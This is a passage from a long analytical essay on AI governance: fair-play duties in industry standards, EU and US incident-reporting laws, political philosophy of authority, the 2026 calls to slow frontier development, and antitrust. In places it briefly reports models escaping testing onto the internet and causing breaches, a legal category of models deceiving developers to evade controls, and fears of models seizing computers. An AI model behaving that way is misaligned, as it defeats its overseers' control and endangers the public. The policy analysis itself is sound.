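Members of a scheme can also appeal to fairness to protect themselves from competition. For example, in the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD ran, rarely quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which raised investors' trading costs. Some dealers harassed rivals who offered a smaller gap. In 1996 the SEC criticised the NASD for failing to deal with these practices and found that dealers had too much influence over the NASD.

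A dealer who stopped helping to maintain the wide gap had benefited from it, but he owed the other dealers nothing because the scheme was unjust to investors. Rawls's requirement that a scheme be just means that no duty of fair play arises in cases like this one.

Safety rules are harder to judge, because a rule can protect the public and also keep competitors out. Suppose the authority requires $20 million of testing before every release. Google could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to give up. If the tests catch dangers that nothing cheaper would catch, the start-up can't call it unfair to have to run them on a dangerous model. But if a $1 million test would catch nearly all the same dangers, the other $19 million mostly protects Google from competition, and the members can't invoke fair play to demand it.

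As long as only the members hold the evidence, outsiders will find it hard to tell which kind of rule they are facing, and they can't be sure that the scheme shares its burdens fairly. Gomez's question about who writes the rules is therefore relevant to whether the rules bind his company at all.

### What a fair procedure would need

Developers need a say in writing the rules meant to bind them. FINRA's members elect some of its governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. People from outside the industry hold more seats than people from within it. The SEC also publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment before deciding whether to approve them. Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source AI on his board. The planned authority could adopt both ideas without waiting for a government. Outsiders wouldn't need a veto, which would let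 any one of them block a rule, but the authority should publish its reasons when it overrules them.

Testing requirements should be proportional to risk. A start-up whose model can break into a bank needs the same hacking tests as Google, while a developer of a simple translation model may need none. The authority could base its fees on revenue instead, because a flat fee would weigh much more heavily on small firms. If six members each paid $10 million a year, the fee would cost a firm with sales of $50 billion 0.02% of its revenue and a firm with sales of $40 million 25%.

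Hassabis would update his thresholds as models improve, which complicates this. If they rise so that only the most advanced models count, a model dangerous enough to test last year could go untested this year, although it is no less dangerous. If they stay fixed, many small developers will eventually cross them. Fixed thresholds fit the principle better where a danger remains the same, provided the tests become cheap enough for small firms.

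A developer also needs a way to challenge a result, because tests can be wrong. In 2025, OpenAI found that an automatic grader had marked some of Claude's harmless answers as failures. A start-up that failed a test because of such an error could lose its customers before anyone noticed. Brokers can appeal FINRA's disciplinary decisions to an internal council, then the SEC, and finally a federal court. In 2024, an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed its case.

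No regulator like the SEC would oversee the planned authority. Its members could agree in advance to accept the decisions of outside arbitrators, whom members and non-member developers would choose together. The arbitrators would have to decide within weeks, because a model would be obsolete by the time its developer won a year-long appeal.

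## European and American laws that bind developers without their consent

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents, whether or not they agreed to. Congress took a similar approach to American stockbrokers. When some stayed out of the body that policed their trade, it eventually made membership compulsory. A company that breaks one of the AI laws risks a fine. It is harder to show that the company also has a moral duty to comply, which would apply even if nobody could catch it.

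### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause very large-scale harm. A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other equally capable models.

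The developer of such a model has four main duties under Article 55, which appears in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU.
3. Keep records of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
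4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

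The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. Independent experts appointed by the Commission filled such gaps in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a signer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Future of Life Institute notes that signers must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers.

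OpenAI has signed the Code, and it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own models on 20 July 2026. If the breach counted as serious, the Code required OpenAI to tell the AI Office by 25 July. The Act exempts pre-release research and testing, so a developer could argue that it has no legal duty to report a breach by an unreleased model. But the Code covers a model's whole life, including its development.

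Neither the Act nor the Code would clearly have required OpenAI to report that one of its teams saw a model get onto the internet without permission in late May. This looks like a near-miss under the Code, and signers have to mention near-misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident. The Code also doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't protect developers from penalties the way American pilots are protected.

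### Meta, xAI and the power to bind non-signers

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the companies that signed the whole Code. It lists Musk's company, xAI, as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign. According to Euronews (2025), Meta objected that the Code would hold back innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI".

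Meta still has every duty in the Act that applies to its models, but it can't show compliance by pointing to the Code, as OpenAI can. A company outside the Code must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 53*. For a model with systemic risk, Meta might propose to report cybersecurity breaches within seven days instead of five, and the Commission would decide whether that was good enough. xAI can rely on the Code for safety, like OpenAI, but must find its own way to show that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and on documenting its models.

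The original Act also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but didn't specify what this would mean for non-signers. Under the strictest interpretation, they could not have complied in another way, so Meta would have had to follow a Code it had publicly rejected. Under a weaker interpretation, the Code would have had official approval across the EU, but Meta could still have proposed an alternative.

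In July 2026, EU lawmakers abolished the Commission's power to approve a code by formal act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that such codes have limited legal effect. Following one doesn't even create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, so lawmakers saw no strict need for formal approval. The Commission can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, and those rules would apply to signers and non-signers alike.

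American courts can also hold a company to a standard it never accepted. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owners at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. A developer that skipped an inexpensive test and caused an accident could similarly lose a lawsuit, even if most of its rivals skipped the test too. Kierans and colleagues therefore argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight, although a court would consider them only after an injured party sued.

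### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or have begun to. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

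- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

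None of the testing breaches of 2026 seems to fit this list, since there are no reports that anyone was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's law would therefore probably have let developers keep all of them secret.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

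| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
| **Start of duties** | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Usual deadline** | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Who receives reports** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
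| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The European Commission can fine a company with revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, so such a company risks a far larger fine from the Commission than from either state.

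Regulators have had little time to use these powers. The Commission's powers began only in August 2026, and New York's law is not yet in force. Federal law could also displace both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order didn't cancel any of them, because only Congress or a court can do that. Congress was deadlocked over AI in September 2026.

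SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise like that, so a company with a vaguer framework is less likely to be fined.

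### Whether the reports become a pool

All three laws impose duties on each developer separately. If Google fails to report an incident, OpenAI has broken no law and has no legal duty to press Google to report it. None of the laws requires a developer to test a rival's model.

A company's duties under EU law can still depend on what other companies have done. Evaluations have to reflect the state of the art, so when one developer publishes a better test, its rivals may have to improve theirs. Signers of the Code also recognise that sharing test methods could save effort, though they don't have to share them. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

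All developers covered by the EU rules send their reports to the same body, the AI Office. A pool must also let developers learn from one another's reports, and the laws do much less to ensure this. The AI Office must protect confidential information and trade secrets, and Article 55 doesn't require it to pass on what it learns. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, with the incidents grouped together. New York's office will also publish annual reports.

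A yearly summary comes too late to help engineers much. If Anthropic had depended on one in 2026 instead of OpenAI's July announcement, it might not have checked its own tests until the following January. It also could not have learned from a count of incidents which test had an open route to the internet.

Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the authority to send developers an anonymized warning within days of a serious report, as NASA's analysts do when pilots report an urgent danger. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it can see reports that competitors would not show one another. Until it has that job, developers that want quick warnings have to rely on private arrangements such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

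### The natural duty to support just institutions

A court can order Meta to obey the AI Act, but this doesn't explain why Meta ought to obey it. Rawls first hoped that fair play would explain why people should obey just laws. By the time he wrote *A Theory of Justice*, he thought fair play could bind only some citizens, mainly those who had chosen to seek office or to benefit from the system in other ways. For everyone else he relied on a natural duty, which binds people morally whether or not they have agreed to it. We already accept natural duties not to be cruel and to help people in serious danger, and Rawls added a duty of justice. Under this duty, we must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us. We must also help to establish just arrangements where there are none, provided this requires little sacrifice.

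On this view, Meta should comply with the law even though it refused to sign the Code, because the EU has a reasonably fair way of making laws and has used it to protect people from dangerous models. Meta may think the law is badly written and campaign to change it. Rawls held that in a reasonably just system we should usually obey even laws we consider unjust, within limits.

Simmons argues that this duty can't tie anyone to a particular institution. If I ought to support just institutions because they are just, I have as much reason to support Denmark's as my own country's, and I might do more good by sending my taxes there. Rawls tries to avoid this result by limiting the duty to institutions that "apply to us", but Simmons asks what those words mean. He imagines a perfectly just Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers that demands dues from philosophers who never joined. Its rules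 mention all philosophers, so in one sense it applies to them all, but it would be absurd to conclude that they must all pay. If an institute applies only to people who have joined it or accepted its benefits, these philosophers owe nothing, but the duty then depends on what people have done and is no longer a natural one.

Jeremy Waldron replied in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) that some just institutions have a limited range because their purpose is to settle matters among a particular set of people. Suppose the families in a valley keep fighting over who owns which field. They need a single court to settle their claims, and each family has a duty to accept its rulings, since a family that refuses puts everyone back in danger of a fight. Someone in the next valley has no fields at stake, so they have no rulings to accept, but they still have a duty not to sabotage the court,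 for example by bribing its judge.

For Waldron, the duty arises only if justice requires somebody to do the work and the institution can do it fairly and effectively. Justice doesn't require anyone to advance philosophers, so nobody does wrong by ignoring the Institute's letters. But an invading army could run the valley's court just as fairly. Waldron accepts that an institution also needs a better claim than its rivals, and that popular support can help to give it one. Even so, one family can't escape the court's rulings by saying that it never supported the court.

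The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is in some ways like the Institute. Its work may be important, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no special claim to write rules for Mistral. The EU has a special claim to write rules in Europe because its elected parliament and national governments made the law, and Meta sells to the people the law protects.

### Raz on authority and coordination

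Raz explains in *The Morality of Freedom* how an authority can bind people without their consent. He argues that an authority should help people do what they already have reason to do. Its authority over them is legitimate if they would act on those reasons better by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. The instructions then replace their judgement, and they shouldn't reopen the question every time they act.

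This is easiest to see when people need to coordinate. Every driver has a reason to avoid collisions, but it doesn't matter whether everyone drives on the left or the right. Once the government has chosen a side, each driver avoids collisions best by keeping to it. The choice can bind even when it isn't the best one. In the earlier example of two firms choosing a testing protocol, A was better than B, but neither firm gained anything unless both chose the same one. If a regulator picks B and each firm can expect the other to obey, each does better by choosing B than by choosing A alone.

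Incident reporting raises many such questions, including whether cases arising from the same test scenario are separate incidents. After the 2026 breaches, Irregular said they were not. The Code partly settles this for its signers by letting them combine similar incidents that happen close together into a single report. Another rule might have been just as good, but developers can compare their records only if they all use the same one.

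Raz thinks authority extends further over some people than others. An expert in medicines who knows better than the government which drugs are safe has less reason to defer to it on that subject. A frontier developer could likewise claim to understand its own model better than the AI Office does. This is a fair reason to give developers some freedom over how they test, but not to let each of them choose its own deadline or definition of an incident, because expertise about one model doesn't create a common standard. A developer also profits from releasing its model, which may make it a worse judge of the dangers than its knowledge would suggest.

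An authority that coordinates badly has a weaker claim to obedience, and having several authorities can be a problem in itself. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer learns that its model broke into a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. If all the rules apply, New York must have a report by 4 March, the AI Office by 6 March at the latest, and California by 16 March. The developer could send the same report to all three within 72 hours. But if the patient had survived unharmed, the AI Office might still want a report and California probably would not, so the two would have different records of what AI models had done.

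### What wage agreements show about binding outsiders

Governments have long bound employers to agreements they never signed. In Germany, a trade union and an employers' association can agree on wages for an industry, and the agreement normally binds only their members. If both ask, the labour ministry can extend the agreement to every employer in the industry. The extension must be in the public interest, and a committee of employers' and workers' representatives must approve it. France extends industry agreements so routinely that they cover nearly all employees, although only about one in ten belongs to a union.

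One purpose is to prevent undercutting. Suppose the members pay cleaners €15 an hour and an outsider pays €13. The outsider saves €200,000 on a contract for 100,000 hours of work, so it can win the contract with a lower bid. A developer that skips the tests its rivals pay for has a similar advantage.

Germany's Constitutional Court upheld these extensions in 1977. Private parties can't make law for outsiders, but the ministry's decision supplies the democratic authority that the agreement lacks. General validity would have worked in much the same way. A decision by the Commission might have bound Meta to the Code, which the signatures of OpenAI and Google could not have done.

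Extending an agreement to firms that didn't sign it can also help large companies drive out small ones. In 2007 an employers' association dominated by Deutsche Post, the former state monopoly, agreed with a union on a minimum wage of up to €9.80 an hour for delivering letters. The government extended it to rival firms, which had been paying less. They complained that Deutsche Post was trying to shut them out. In 2010 the Federal Administrative Court struck down the extension because the ministry had not given the rivals a proper chance to comment.

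The smaller developers who accuse Silicon Valley of forming a cartel have the same fear. The EU's procedure for the Code was better than the German ministry's. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting, and developers large and small could comment on several drafts before independent experts settled the text. Cohere, whose chief executive made the cartel accusation, signed the Code.

### A Chinese laboratory whose model is used everywhere

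An extended wage agreement can protect cleaners in Berlin partly because their work has to be done there, but a Chinese laboratory can supply its model to Berlin from China.

The AI Act applies to a laboratory based outside the EU if it offers its model in the EU as part of its business, even for free. The laboratory must appoint a representative in the EU, and it can't avoid the duties on systemic risk by making the model open. No Chinese company was among the first signers of the Code, as TechInformed noted, and the Commission's later list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Like Meta, they would have to show by other means that they comply.

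But some Chinese models may fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission could still designate such a model if it proved capable enough. It could also fine a company with business in Europe, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

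The laboratory's moral duties are harder to determine. China has its own regulators and its own rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, so Simmons could fairly ask why a laboratory in Hangzhou should support the AI Office in particular. Waldron's answer depends on whom the laboratory's conduct affects. By offering its model to Europeans, the laboratory exposes them to its failures and so comes within the range of the institution that protects them. It can leave that range by withdrawing the model from Europe, although this will do little about copies already in use. Even a laboratory that never enters the European market has an outsider's duty not to undermine the law, for instance by helping European customers obtain a model it knows is illegal there.

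If the model is used everywhere, this reasoning could make its developer answerable to nearly two hundred governments. Most duties would be easy to combine, since a careful test in one country is as informative in another. Reporting would be much harder to combine if every government had its own form, deadline and definitions.

On Raz's account, the AI Office's claim to the laboratory's obedience depends on how much the office helps the laboratory act on reasons it already has. The laboratory has a reason to warn others about dangerous failures, but reporting them to an office that keeps reports confidential does little to warn anyone. If the AI Office passed anonymous warnings to every developer that reported to it, including those in China, the laboratory would have a much better reason to follow the office's rules.

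Rawls's duty of justice also applies where no suitable institution exists yet. No organization now collects incident reports from both Chinese and American developers, and founding one could take years. In the meantime, the developers could take an easy step towards it by agreeing on one definition of an incident and using it in the reports they already owe their own governments.

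## The 2026 calls to slow development, rivals who refuse and competition law

The European, Californian and New York laws specify what developers must report, but none limits how fast a developer can build more capable models. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said the industry should slow down. Slowing down is a harder case for joint duties than pooling incident reports, because a firm that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and an agreement among rivals to slow down together may break competition law.

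### Amodei's call and Anthropic's delay

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. The company said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to "pace the frontier". In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, this phrase means controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability.

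Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that developers were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misbehaving models could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

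Amodei didn't propose to stop training models. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
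3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November. It proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic made the decision alone, so on Gilbert's account it can also cancel the delay alone, and no rival could complain that it had broken a joint commitment.

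Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

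Anthropic is also trying a measure that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it does research on more capable models with any model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five.

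These estimates concern only when dangerous abilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the next model, even if that model appears only three days later than it would have. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic gave anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to answer that.

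### When slowing down pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) may be too pessimistic in comparing the developers' choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to slow down without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Firm 1's gain, then Firm 2's, counting both profit and safety.

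| | Firm 2 slows | Firm 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1 continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does best if both slow down, but a firm that slows down alone gets nothing. Let *p* be Firm 1's estimate of the probability that Firm 2 will slow down. Slowing is then worth 4*p* to Firm 1 on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above two thirds. If Firm 1 puts *p* at 80%, slowing is worth 3.2 and continuing 2.8. If it puts *p* at 50%, slowing is worth 2 and continuing 2.5, so it continues. Two firms that both want a slowdown can therefore keep racing because neither is sure enough that the other will slow down.

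Now suppose a firm gains 5, instead of 3, by continuing while its rival slows down. Continuing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from slowing down. Even a firm that is certain its rival will slow down does better by continuing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, which trust can't solve but a fine could. If a government imposed a fine of 3 on any firm that continued, that firm would get 2 instead of 4 when its rival slowed down, and −1 instead of 0 when its rival continued, so it would do better to slow down in either case.

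Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early description of this problem for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could push developers to invest too little in safety, and identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust, which corresponds to a higher *p* in the example. The other four change the gains, and so change how much trust a firm needs before slowing down is in its interest.

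| Change to the original example | Slowing pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Slowing together is worth more (6 instead of 4) | 40% |
| Slowing alone is less costly (1 instead of 0) | 50% |
| Continuing alone is worth less (2 instead of 3) | 50% |
| Racing each other is worse (1 instead of 2) | 50% |

Outside evaluators can raise *p*, because a firm can be more confident that its rival has slowed down if someone independent has checked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in early September, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

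The firms may also disagree about what they stand to gain. A chief executive who fears that a race will end in disaster won't put much value on winning it, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may value winning highly. One firm led by such a sceptic is enough to keep both racing. Suppose Firm 1 would gain 3 by continuing alone and Firm 2 would gain 5. Firm 2 will continue whatever Firm 1 does. If Firm 1 knows this, it will continue too, since 2 is better than 0.

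When more than two firms are involved, the sceptical one may be abroad. Amodei estimates that American developers are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. Lifland thinks making very advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so an American slowdown won't be enough without an international agreement.

### What a firm owes when its rivals refuse

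A firm may have a duty to slow down even when doing so is unprofitable. Some philosophers deny that separate firms can have a joint duty. If frontier developers do have a joint duty to slow down and some of them refuse, this is a case of partial compliance, in which some of those who share a duty don't do their part. Philosophers disagree about how much the others must still do.

Sean Aas argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015) that doubts about other people excuse you from acting only if you stand ready to act with them. This deals with the problem of the three bystanders who all announce at once that they won't help. None of them stood ready to help, so for Aas none is excused.

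Anthropic has a fairly good claim to be ready to do its part. It has asked its rivals to cooperate, admitted evaluators who could check what it does, and delayed a training run. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think its June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The later delay is some evidence against him, if Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more serious objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's own race to build superintelligence leads others to race too. A firm can't use its rivals' unwillingness to slow down as an excuse if it helped to cause that unwillingness.

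A developer that keeps going at full speed could also be excused on Aas's view, but it should say what it would do if its rivals slowed down, and accept checks that let them see whether it kept its word. Praising the idea of a slowdown would not be enough. Zuckerberg can't use this excuse, because he rejects industry-wide coordination. He would have to argue that developers have no duty to slow down together.

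Liam Murphy is more concerned with how much a willing party must give up. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that the duty to benefit others is a project we share, and that nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose a six-week delay would cost Anthropic $300 million if all its rivals delayed too, but $900 million if it delayed alone, because customers would leave. If the losses build up evenly, Anthropic would reach Murphy's limit of $300 million after two weeks alone and could then resume training. If delaying alone did no good, Anthropic should spend the same amount on something more useful, such as safety research that it shares with everyone.

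Under Murphy's principle, rivals' refusal may keep a firm's share of the sacrifice from growing, but the firm still owes that share. The principle also covers only the duty to benefit others, and the duty not to endanger them is stricter. A driver whose brakes have failed must stop even if everyone else is driving with bad brakes. The reason Amodei gave for the delay was that Anthropic's security and alignment weren't yet good enough for its next generation of models. If training those models without better protection would endanger the public, Anthropic must wait, however long its rivals carry on.

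Other philosophers think Murphy asks too little. Suppose two adults see two children drowning in a pond, and either adult could easily save both. One adult walks away. The other saves one child, her fair share, and then leaves too. Murphy accepts that she has met the demands of his principle, though we may find her appallingly callous. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), and Zofia Stemplowska, in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016), defend a duty to take up the slack, which means doing some of what others have left undone. The adult who stays can fairly resent the one who left, but that grievance is between the two adults and doesn't justify letting the second child die.

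This seems right about the pond, but Anthropic can't take up all the slack in the same way. The adult who stays can reach the second child, whereas no delay at Anthropic would hold back a model at Google. If a rival refuses to slow down, Anthropic can still do some of the safety work the rival has neglected. It could publish its alignment methods, help pay for independent testing, or lobby for a law that would slow everyone down. A duty to take up the slack therefore supports more shared safety work, but it supports longer delays only where they would influence others.

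A long delay could even do harm if a careless firm took the lead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with an 80% chance that AI goes well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if any of its rivals does. On those figures, stopping alone would be a mistake for Anthropic. But every developer can make the same argument, and if four firms each think they are the safest, at least three are wrong.

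### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, whose signers wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

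The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Anthropic's November delay is therefore the kind of decision they say they accept.

The four companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Their leaders had already taken different positions on the law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. By early December, no ruling or settlement had been reported.

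The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories. It held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. Four executives who praise the same essay may simply share an opinion. In his reply, as Huamani quotes it, Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety rules but didn't promise to delay anything.

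Speaking in public is not in itself a defense for the companies. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to explain how his company would end a price war with its main rival. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to fix prices, and Valassis settled in 2006. Prices are a much more familiar subject for a cartel than AI safety, but an essay asking rivals to slow down could raise a similar concern.

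The evidence that would help the plaintiffs would also support the claim that the four companies now owe it to one another to slow down. Their leaders spoke openly, and each knew what the others had said, as Gilbert's account of joint commitment requires, but they named no speed, date or training run. Unless they privately agreed on something more definite, they probably formed neither an unlawful agreement nor a joint commitment to slow down.

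### Testing, incident reports and agreements on pace

The suit concerns pace and shouldn't scare developers away from every kind of cooperation. The November 2025 legal analysis *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* distinguishes several concerns under American antitrust law, including limits on output, the division of markets and the exchange of sensitive information. Joint testing and incident sharing mainly raise the last concern. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's released models without discussing prices or future products, and a developer can report a jailbreak without revealing when it will release its next model. An agreement on pace limits what the firms produce, which is much closer to what a cartel does.

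American courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering justifications. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A well-designed testing arrangement should do well under the second approach, since it can improve every product and leaves the firms free to compete. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange is similar.

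A European case about diesel cars shows which kinds of technical cooperation a regulator may punish and which it may allow. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met regularly to discuss a fluid that cleans exhaust gases. They agreed on the size of its tanks and how far a car should be able to drive between refills. All three could clean exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement meant they didn't have to compete to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, even though the companies had not fixed prices. It spared Daimler because Daimler had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their joint work was acceptable, including a standard opening for the tanks and discussions about the fluid's quality.

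A shared method for testing AI models is like the standard opening, because firms can use the same one and still compete to build the best product. A joint promise to wait six weeks before training is more like the agreement on tanks, because it limits how quickly each product improves. But the carmakers' agreement left the public with dirtier air, while a slowdown might make people safer. A regulator could take that into account, but developers can't assume that a court would.

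Rules about when a model is safe enough to release fall in between. If several developers agree not to release a model until it passes a particular test, the delay depends on the result, and a firm whose model passes can release it at once. Such an agreement is easier to defend than a fixed delay, though a test that no rival could pass in under a year would have much the same effect.

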